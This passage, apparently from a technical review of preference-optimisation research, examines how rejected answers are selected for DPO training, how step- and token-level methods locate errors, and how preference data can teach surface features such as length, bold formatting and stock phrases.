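| RL, then DPO with wrong answers from rejection sampling | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO with negatives from a generator trained on an AI judge's ratings | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
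| RL, then DPO with plausible negatives | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible negatives were the only kind that improved on reinforcement learning for all three models, but by just 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. Scores rose in 14 of the 21 comparisons. Every model improved on MATH500 and on two years of the AIME competition, but got worse on AMC, another competition. The largest AIME gain, from 11.0% to 14.7%, is 11 more correct attempts out of 300. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning, but the table doesn't support that figure. It matches the 7B model's lead over SFT on wrong reasoning.

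The lead of plausible answers over ordinary wrong answers is larger, at 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Some of it comes from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Two of the models trained on ordinary wrong answers scored 21.2% on it, worse than guessing among four options, so the training may have damaged how they present answers. Without GPQA, Llama scores higher when trained on ordinary wrong answers (28.5) than on plausible ones (27.8).

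Di and colleagues ran a better test of plausibility by changing the generator's reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without first using reinforcement learning. Its mathematics average rose from 33.3 to 34.5 with the full reward, but fell to 32.3 when they removed the reward model's score. That score was the part of the reward that made mistakes convincing, so it may have determined whether the pairs helped. Even with the full reward, the model did worse than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

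It is harder to tell how convincing the mistakes were. The reward model scored them almost as highly as right answers, but the generator had been trained to raise that score. A separate model's classification of the errors gives some independent evidence that the two kinds of wrong answer differ. The generator's errors were mostly false facts, theorems and definitions, while the ordinary wrong answers mostly had faulty logic.

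There is also a confound, since every chosen answer came from the target model and every rejected one from the generator. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement on Tülu-3-8B-SFT in *AIR*, a study of how to build preference data. The model averaged 23.4 on three benchmarks when it wrote all the chosen answers and other models wrote all the rejected ones, compared with 29.4 when either source could supply either answer. The researchers suspect that it learned to recognise the source. Plausible negatives might work better if the generator also supplied some of the chosen answers.

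### Bad, but not the worst

When no program can check the answers, developers usually pair the student's highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this stops working as the number of answers per prompt grows. With 200 instead of 5, most of their models did not improve, and some got worse.

To find out why, they picked seven answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores when the chosen answer was the best of 200.

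| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B, SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below average | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Average | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

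Every model did best when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below average. On a bell curve, only about 2% of answers are worse than that, so the best rejected answer is still very poor compared with the model's other answers. But results change fairly little around this point, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an average answer did almost as well. The clear failures are at the extremes, especially when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one.

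The worst answers were easy to tell from the best. Pairing the two gave the lowest training loss, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) suggests another cause, the squeezing that results from penalising answers that are already extremely improbable.

Based on their finding, Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected answer and the best of a much larger number as the chosen one. They treat the worst of 5 as roughly two standard deviations below average, though on a bell curve it averages only about 1.2 below. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 when trained this way and 42.0 when trained on the best and worst of all 400. But a previous study had reached 48.2 with only 5 samples per prompt, so the method mostly prevents the drop that extra sampling would otherwise cause.

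Pan and colleagues had only five answers per prompt, so their pairs would rarely have included the near ties or extreme failures that hurt results here. That may be why their AlpacaEval 2 scores for Open Assistant 2 prompts stayed between 19.2 and 20.9, whichever of four grades of rejected answer they paired with the best one.

He and colleagues also found that pairs with a medium gap in quality worked best. A judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers compared pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more. The middle group beat the small-gap group by 1.3 points on average and the large-gap group by 5.4. In the large-gap group, the rejected answer scored 5 at most, and the answers came from 17 models of varying ability, so many of those pairs probably contained obvious failures.

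This is consistent with the plateau Geng and colleagues found for larger deltas, because they varied the average gap between two models, whereas He and colleagues sorted individual pairs. The margin also mattered less than the quality of the chosen answers. When He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, moderate margins raised the average score by 0.45 points, and higher-scoring chosen answers then added 1.4.

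### Do near ties have any use?

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, propose keeping pairs with nearly tied ratings but training on them differently. They first confirmed that DPO does worse on pairs with smaller rating margins. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the clear pairs, from largest margin to smallest, and then runs SFT on the chosen answers from pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5.

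On LLaMA-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.4 with plain DPO to 14.4. On Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, the score fell from 20.4 to 16.6. The method is very sensitive to the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the score to 3.8, about where the model had started.

The title overstates the result, because SFT ignores the rejected answer. The chosen answers helped, and the final round of SFT may have helped too, because it curbed the long replies DPO had encouraged. Chosen answers from pairs with a clear winner might have worked just as well. The results give no reason to think that a model can learn much from the contrast between two nearly equal answers.

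### Poor questions make poor pairs

Sometimes the prompt makes the rejected answers too easy to spot. If someone asks only "How much are the pens?", the model can ask for details or make up a price, and training on that pair teaches it nothing about multiplying by the price of a pack.

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled several answers to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts. The best and worst answers to unclear or incomplete prompts both had lower reward scores than their counterparts for good prompts. The researchers argue that such prompts supply weaker chosen answers and trivially bad rejected ones, whose effect on DPO training soon fades.

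Their remedy is to rewrite the prompt. The student writes two answers, and if either scores below a threshold, GPT-4o criticises the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and revises it. The student then answers again, for up to three rounds. With DPO, this raised LLaMA3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 11.9 to 18.8 and Mistral-7B's from 13.0 to 14.6. Discarding examples by reward score, rather than rewriting prompts, lowered LLaMA3-8B's score to 9.0.

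When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the gain for LLaMA3-8B shrank to about 2 points, so part of the larger improvement may depend on using one reward model for both jobs. Rewriting also improved both the chosen and rejected answers. Other studies found that the quality of chosen answers matters a lot, so better chosen answers could explain most of the benefit. He and colleagues found good prompts in a way that takes less work, by keeping those on which different models get similar scores. This added 1.1 points to their average.

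### When the rejected answer is right

The more plausible a rejected answer is, the more likely it is to be a good answer with the wrong label. Suppose a checker marks 1,000 answers as wrong, but 50 of them are right, because the answer key has errors or the checker misread the layout. Then 5% of the labels are wrong. If a developer keeps only the 100 most convincing answers, and 40 of the 50 right ones are among them, 40% of the remaining labels are wrong, eight times the original rate.

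The DPO gradient shows what such errors do. In a correctly labelled pair, the push towards the better answer has strength σ(−m), where m is now the margin in favour of the answer that is truly better. In a mislabelled pair, the push goes the other way with strength σ(m). If a share ε of otherwise similar pairs is mislabelled, the average push is

(1 − ε) × σ(−m) − ε × σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

With no errors, this starts at 0.5. With 20% errors it starts at 0.3, so the model learns more slowly, and it reaches zero when m is about 1.39. At that point, each mislabelled pair pushes four times as hard as a correctly labelled one, and the 20% cancel out the 80%. With 50% errors, the pushes cancel from the start. (A real model can also memorise individual pairs, including the mislabelled ones.)

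When Di and colleagues stopped requiring their generator to give wrong answers, correct answers could end up among the rejected ones. Training then lowered the student's average mathematics score from 33.3 to 27.0.

Mislabelled pairs are common in ordinary preference data too. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asked for only a category number. The chosen answer gave the right number, 13, then a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong solutions. The rejected answer gave 13 and a short explanation. In a small check by Lee and colleagues, the reward model's label matched the majority choice of three people in 71.4% of cases.

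A large reward margin doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Less is More* (2025) reports that pairs with the largest margins under one reward model can look ambiguous to another of similar ability. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the student preferred the right one by 5.5. Their score for choosing pairs is

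alignment potential = |reward margin| − |student's margin|

The student's margin is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, multiplied by a constant. The score is highest for pairs that the reward model separates clearly and the student does not. Without the absolute values, the mislabelled pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7 and look very useful. With them, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score, rather than a random 40%, raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another.

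The safeguard can also discard useful pairs. A student that strongly prefers £12 to £8 would produce the same pattern as a reward model that had made a mistake, so the score would discard both pairs. A developer most needs reliable labels for the pairs that could correct a student's most confident errors.

Other methods try to limit the damage during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several, including one that softens every label according to the expected error rate and one that filters out suspect pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects suspect labels, and its models beat plain DPO in 56.75% and 61.25% of comparisons in two tests judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. But errors with a pattern are harder to handle than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers reversed labels to favour shorter answers.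 When they reversed at least 20% of the labels, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO. Errors among highly plausible negatives also have a pattern, because they fall mainly on good answers.

### Choosing by how reliable the label is

The evidence supports choosing rejected answers differently depending on where the label comes from. If a dependable check shows that an answer is wrong, a plausible mistake is the better negative, and a small reward margin doesn't justify discarding it. The developer should inspect a sample of the most convincing rejected answers for errors in the check. On present evidence, the benefit over reinforcement learning alone is about half a point, so training a special generator may not be worth the effort.

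If the label comes only from a reward model or a judge, the rejected answer should be a genuine attempt that is clearly worse than the chosen one. A reasonable default is to pair the worst of about five samples from the student with the best answer available. Near ties are better left out of DPO. If every poor answer to a prompt is a trivial failure, the prompt probably needs rewriting. The evidence for these defaults comes mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from benchmarks with AI judges.

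£12 is a good rejected answer to the pen question because anyone can check the sum. But a parent asking for advice might have preferred the reply that a judge ranks just below the best.

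## Can training point to the words or steps that went wrong?

In the near miss "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12", the number of packs and the multiplication are right. The only mistake is the price, £3, which makes the total wrong. A label on the whole answer doesn't show where the mistake is, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected answer.

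If the chosen answer opens with the same words as the rejected one, the pushes on those words cancel. But if it reads "Four packs at £2 each cost £8", nothing offsets the push against "12 pens make 4 packs", and the model becomes less likely to write a sound first step. Penalising the final "12" is unhelpful whatever the chosen answer says, because 12 correctly completes "4 × £3 = £".

### Penalising only the words that an editor changed

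FIGA, a method from *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), was an early attempt at directing the penalty at specific words. The researchers had a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, answer a large set of prompts. They kept 17,333 prompts for which a reward model scored Alpaca's answer low and a reference answer much higher. ChatGPT then revised each poor answer using the reference as a guide and changing as little as possible, much as GPT-4-turbo later did for CLAIR. The revisions took 39 edits on average, while turning the poor answers into the reference answers would have taken 76.

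A program compares the two versions and finds which tokens the revision added, removed or replaced. The loss is:

L = −Σ a × log π(token of the revised answer) + Σ b × log π(token of the original answer)

The weight a is 1 for tokens that the revision introduced, and b is 0.5 for tokens that it removed or replaced. Both are 0 for unchanged tokens. If the editor corrects the near miss, the loss becomes

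L = −[log π(2) + log π(8)] + 0.5 × [log π(3) + log π(12)]

where each probability depends on the text before the token. The sound opening drops out.

Because penalties can make training unstable, Guo and colleagues applied them only to tokens with a probability above about 0.55. In the pen example, the mistaken "3" has a probability of 0.27, so FIGA would not penalise it. The probability of the correct "12" after "4 × £3 = £" is probably close to 1, so FIGA would penalise that instead. It would still correct the price, but only by rewarding the "2".

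The table shows averages over seven scores, one of which comes from the reward model that the researchers used to select the data.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 31.1 |
| DPO | 32.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without penalties | 34.2 |
| FIGA, penalising only the less probable edited tokens | 29.3 |
| FIGA, penalising all edited tokens | 28.1 |

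FIGA beat DPO by 2.2 points, and nearly half of that came from TruthfulQA. The penalties added only 0.7 points, so most of the benefit came from concentrating on the words the editor had put in. Penalising every edited token did far more damage than the well-aimed penalties did good. It left the model worse than before training, and its MMLU score fell from 39.2 to 28.1, not far above guessing. The squeezing effect may partly explain this damage, since some of the edited tokens were already improbable.

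### Training on the first wrong step

Solutions to mathematics problems divide naturally into steps, so a developer can aim at a step instead of a word. In *Step-DPO* (2024), Lai, Tian and colleagues point out that most wrong solutions start correctly and go wrong partway through. They build each pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong final answers.
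2. A person or GPT-4 reads each solution up to its first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
3. The model continues several times from the last correct step. The researchers keep a continuation that reaches the right answer, and its first step becomes the chosen one.

The loss is the same as for DPO, except that the correct steps are part of the prompt. For the pens, the prompt would be the question plus "12 pens make 4 packs", the chosen step "4 × £2 = £8" and the rejected step "4 × £3 = £12". Training can no longer penalise the correct first step, though it still penalises the correct multiplication in the rejected step.

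Lai and colleagues compared the two methods using 5,000 pairs for each. The scores are for MATH.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B, after SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test has 5,000 problems, so chance could account for the smaller model's lead of 0.8 points. The larger model's lead of 1.6 points is better evidence. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the smaller model reached only 55.1. The researchers infer that the model learns more easily from its own correct steps, but the gap is again small.

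### Estimating what each step is worth

Having someone read every wrong solution is expensive. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, located the errors by sampling instead. They stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it several times, and check the final answers:

Q(step) = the chance of reaching the right answer after that step

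advantage(step) = Q(step) − Q(previous step)

Suppose the model reaches £8 in 60% of its continuations from "12 pens make 4 packs", but in only 2% once it has written "4 × £3". The second step has an advantage of 0.02 − 0.60 = −0.58, so we can tell that the solution went wrong there without reading the working.

In practice, Setlur and colleagues defined Q as the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A 60% chance of success per attempt becomes 99%, and a 2% chance becomes about 10%. A clumsy step that leaves a 30% chance per attempt still gets 83%, so low values belong mostly to steps from which the model can't recover. Q therefore measures how likely the model is to succeed after a step, not whether the step is true.

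They estimated these values for eight wrong solutions to each problem and cut each solution off after its worst step. They used the shortened solution as the rejected answer and a complete correct solution as the chosen one. Unlike Step-DPO, this version still penalises the sound steps before the error. The researchers' theory shows that training on such pairs is equivalent to a form of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, but this result assumes that both answers share the steps before the error.

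The researchers tested the method on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter models, using new problems that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Adding the shortened wrong solutions worked as well as SFT on eight times as many. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions didn't improve on SFT, even with a tuned β.

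The eightfold figure refers to the amount of data, and accuracy rose much less. In the researchers' fitted curves, the error rate under SFT is proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times as much data therefore multiplies the error rate by 8^−0.15 = 0.73 on GSM8K and by 8^−0.05 = 0.90 on MATH, which removes about a quarter of the errors on GSM8K and a tenth on MATH. The method also needs more sampling in exchange for fewer new problems. If each of the eight wrong solutions has six steps and the model continues five times from each step, one problem takes 240 continuations.

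The same estimates can find bad steps in correct solutions. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and gets some more from her family. The model's solution included the pointless step "100 × 2 = 200" but reached the right answer. It would pass a check of the final answer, and SFT would teach the model to include such steps. But the step had a low advantage. When Setlur and colleagues also cut correct solutions at such steps and used the shortened solutions as rejected answers, the error rate on MATH fell further at every data size.

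### Later work on steps

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues criticise Step-DPO for using only the first wrong step and for relying on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a reward model on automatically generated labels and use its scores for every step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes automatic labelling, which counts a step as correct if it is consistent with the right final answer across at least eight sampled continuations.

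Developers can also put the error in deliberately. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a step the developer has picked. The location is therefore known from the start, as it is with tool calls that contain one planted mistake, but the model might not make the same error on its own.

*GPO* (2025), which also concentrates training on critical steps, reports higher scores than plain DPO in seven comparisons, with gains of about 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were both from 20.0% to 26.7%, the difference that two more correct answers out of 30 would make. Researchers have since extended the approach to AI agents. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps in a failed attempt to see which caused the failure, then pairs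 the faulty step with a corrected one.

### One token at a time

Some faults lie in a single word or phrase. For example, language models overuse certain names and phrases in fiction. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) report in *Antislop* that the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. They train models to avoid this overuse with a method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO).

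The training data comes from a program that watches the model write. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, which becomes the rejected token. The model's other plausible choices at that point become the chosen ones. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, "Elara" is rejected and "Nadia", "Freya" and others are chosen. Nothing else in the story affects the loss, which has three parts:

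L = L_pref + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_rest

L_pref raises the score of each chosen token until it leads the rejected token by a set margin. If "Freya" is chosen over "Elara" and the margin is 2, L_pref has full weight while "Elara" is ahead, half weight when "Freya" leads by 1, and none once "Freya" leads by 2. L_target discourages large changes in the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens. L_rest discourages any change in the scores of all other tokens, which limits the side effects of penalizing a token.

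The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. GPT-5 judged writing quality. Diversity measures the range of vocabulary relative to the original model, which is set at 100.

| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
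| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

Both methods trained on the same single-token data, so this compares their losses and doesn't test training on whole answers. DPO damaged the model's writing even though it penalised exactly the right token, because its loss doesn't switch off at a margin or protect the other tokens. Raising β to 1 reduced the damage but also removed fewer of the banned patterns. With FTPO, Llama 3.3 70B tended to become repetitive, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression dropped to 66%.

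### Giving every token a weight

Most answers can't be checked against a list of banned words, so several methods keep the whole answer in the DPO loss but weight each token's contribution. The methods differ in how they choose the weights.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, did this for complex instructions, such as a request for a ten-word sentence that ends in "t" and has no word starting with "n". A model breaks the instruction into separate requirements and drops some of them. Its answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen one, and its answer to the reduced instruction becomes the rejected one. The token weights come from entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a token in the rejected answer, the weight is

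w = entropy given the reduced instruction / entropy given the full instruction

with an upper limit of 2. For a token in the chosen answer, the fraction is the other way up.

The reasoning behind this formula is puzzling. The researchers treat low entropy as a sign that a token fits the instruction, yet the formula penalizes rejected tokens most where the full instruction produces low entropy. Entropy also describes a position in the text, regardless of which token the model writes there, so at the price in the pen problem it is the same whether the next token is "2" or "3".

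The weights still helped in some tests. With training instructions that Llama 3 8B Instruct had written itself, plain DPO on these pairs raised the share of test instructions the model followed in full from 24% to 28%, and DPO with the weights raised it to 32%. With existing instructions, the share rose to 30% with or without the weights. On AlpacaEval 2, the weights added 2.4 points in the first setting and 2.8 in the second. They also seemed to prevent a loss of coding ability, though the coding test is small.

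In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to judge the two answers in each training example. They then weight each token by the model's attention to it, which shows how heavily the model draws on that token. This takes two extra passes through the model per example. They report better results than earlier preference methods on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which all rely on AI judges.

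### How much of the gain comes from better aim?

The broadest recent comparison is by Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*. Their own method measures whether penalising a rejected token would undo what the model learns from the chosen answer. It calculates the gradient that would make the rejected token more likely and takes its dot product with the gradient for the chosen answer. It does the same with the average gradient for all chosen answers in the dataset, and keeps the larger result, s. The token's weight is

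w = σ(−s / largest |s| in the answer)

If "4 packs" has a similar gradient to the chosen answer, s is positive and the penalty shrinks. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token is still penalized, and the heaviest penalty is at most 2.7 times the lightest.

In the examples Dutulescu and colleagues show, tokens near the point where an answer goes wrong get larger weights than tokens that merely follow from the error. This pattern suits the near miss, which calls for a heavy penalty on "3" and a light one on "12". A simpler method called AAO exempts any rejected token from the penalty if it closely matches one in the chosen answer, regardless of context. It could exempt the wrong total because "12" also appears in "12 pens".

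The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs from the model's developers and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks over three runs. Plain DPO scored 41.0, and three earlier token-weighting methods scored 40.5, 40.9 and 41.3. GAW-PO scored 42.0, but it used five times plain DPO's learning rate, which could explain the difference.

A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied β. The methods did about equally well at high values of β. DPO peaked at around β = 0.02 and had lost nearly all its ability by β = 0.002, where GAW-PO scored best. At β = 0.002, the researchers also tried weights that did not depend on what each token does.

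| Weights on rejected tokens | Average | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Halving every penalty was enough to prevent the collapse. A likely reason is that the chosen answer then counts for more in the margin. In the earlier pen example, DPO gave two outcomes the same margin of 0.7. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected answer, the margin is 0.44 when the good answer becomes more probable and 0.19 when it becomes less probable, so the loss is lower for the first outcome.

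Targeting the errors more accurately added another 2.1 points, but the gain falls to 1.0 without HumanEval+. The three kinds of weights did about equally well on the mathematics benchmarks, even though one would expect the location of an error to matter a great deal there.

### Finding the fault, and getting it wrong

Automatic methods save human labour but use a lot of computing. Calculating the weights for GAW-PO took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run. A developer can reuse the weights, but *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens that seem most important to DPO change considerably during training, so weights fixed at the start may become less accurate.

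Pointing training to the wrong words or steps can be worse than pointing to none, as with FIGA's badly aimed penalties and the random weights in the GAW-PO experiment. Setlur and colleagues describe how such an error can grow during training. If a model often includes a pointless step and still gets the right answer, the value estimated for that step from samples may be high. Training then makes the step more common, which raises its estimated value again. On a toy problem, the method also stopped helping when they started from a model that had memorised its training data, because every step of a memorised solution looked safe.

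Other faults can't be traced to particular words. When ChatGPT revised answers for FIGA, it first sorted them by what was wrong: too little detail, inaccuracy, poor structure, or something else such as being off-topic. Of these, only inaccuracy can usually be traced to particular words. For example, the answer "12 pens cost £8" doesn't show its working. An editor who adds the working replaces only the word "cost", which wasn't a mistake. If an editor moves a paragraph, a word-by-word comparison treats it as deleted in one place and added in another. FIGA could then penalise every sentence in the paragraph, even though only its position was wrong.

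Antislop runs into the same limit with the sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y". Paech and colleagues removed the pattern with the program that checks the text as the model writes it and can go back and try again, instead of training the model to avoid it. That program slows generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Even a perfect search for faulty words would find nothing to penalise in an essay that never mentions the main objection to its argument.

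## Do preference pairs teach surface features of their own?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy the form of a good answer along with its substance. A preference pair cancels out whatever its two answers share, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) can still teach surface features, because a model can lower its loss by learning any difference that recurs between chosen and rejected answers, whether or not it relates to quality. The model that turned almost every word into a bold heading had learned such a difference.

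### Why more data may not remove the habit

Irrelevant features gain weight early in training but may not keep it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the solution DPO converges to if the margin is a weighted sum of features and stays small. They call a feature spurious if it predicts the labels in the training data without affecting quality.

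A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers about the price of a pen. In 800 pairs, only the chosen answer has the right price. In the other 200, both answers have it and the judge chose for some other reason. In both groups, exactly one answer in each pair includes a compliment such as "Great question!", and 90% of the time it is the chosen answer.

Score a feature +1 if only the chosen answer has it, −1 if only the rejected answer has it and 0 if there is no difference. The average is then 0.8 for the price and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the compliment. With weights in units of 2/β, training settles where

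0.80 × w_price + 0.64 × w_compliment = 0.80

0.64 × w_price + 1.00 × w_compliment = 0.80

The numbers on the right are the two averages, and those on the left are average products: price times price, price times compliment, and compliment times compliment. The solution gives the price a weight of 0.74 and the compliment a weight of 0.33, so flattery gets more than two-fifths as much weight as the correct price. Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would not change the averages, so both weights would stay the same.

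The compliment keeps some weight because the price doesn't explain every label. If the price decided all 1,000 pairs, the compliment would gain weight at first and then lose all of it. Moya and colleagues prove that spurious features "generically" keep some weight, which allows for such exceptions. Ordinary preference data, in which judges choose for many reasons, is probably more like the first case.

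The habit does little harm as long as compliments and right answers appear together, but it becomes harmful when a model has to choose between a flattering wrong answer and a plain right one.

### Longer answers

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs, then used those reward models to train 7-billion-parameter language models by reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the paper compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, while 27% remained on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

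They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the three sets, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than training with the length formula did (141 tokens against 118), but they won only 48% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description.

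*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. In the paper's two datasets, chosen answers were only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones on average. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, exaggerating a small difference as happened with the headings.

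Their correction adds a length term to the margin:

m_length = m + α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)

A longer chosen answer starts with a positive margin, so it gets a smaller push. With α = 0.05, a chosen answer that is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5, which lowers the initial push from 0.50 to σ(−0.5) = 0.38. If the chosen answer is 10 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.62. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which an answer was chosen for its quality despite being shorter.

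Models trained with the length term wrote far shorter answers than models trained with plain DPO, though still slightly longer ones than the SFT model, and their win rates hardly changed. Raising β also keeps answers short, but when the two methods produced answers of the same length, the length term gave win rates nearly 20% higher on one dataset and nearly 15% higher on the other. Another variant, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance.

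Correcting the data has proved harder. Singhal and colleagues balanced their pairs so that the chosen answer was no more likely to be the longer one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the conversations, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some long answers are better because they contain more information, so removing every trace of length can also remove useful signal.

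### Bold text, emojis and "rather than"

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87.25% for links, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists. In existing preference data, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, though less strongly, and did not favor emojis or links.

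Very few pairs can teach a reward model such a bias. The researchers removed every answer with bold text from a dataset, then added pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data. The reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of pairs favouring lists raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. These few pairs have a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicts them. A developer who inspected a random sample of 100 pairs would probably see at most one of them.

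Removing some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. One reward model in the study had been trained further to remove several known biases, but it still preferred bold text 77.5% of the time, and its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both, even when the reward model that labelled the pairs had been trained on data containing neither.

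Phrases may spread in the same way. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied phrases that contrast a point with an alternative. They found "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language processing as in papers from 2019. To see whether preference data could be responsible, they compared chosen and rejected answers in four public datasets. The table shows how much a phrase multiplies the odds that a judge chooses an answer containing it, after correcting for length. A value of 1 means no effect.

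| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Judges in all four datasets favoured answers containing "not only X but Y", and judges in three favoured answers containing "rather than". Results for plain "not X but Y" were mixed. Both AI judges disfavoured it, while HelpSteer3's human judges favoured it. These are correlations, and answers with such phrases may be better in other ways.

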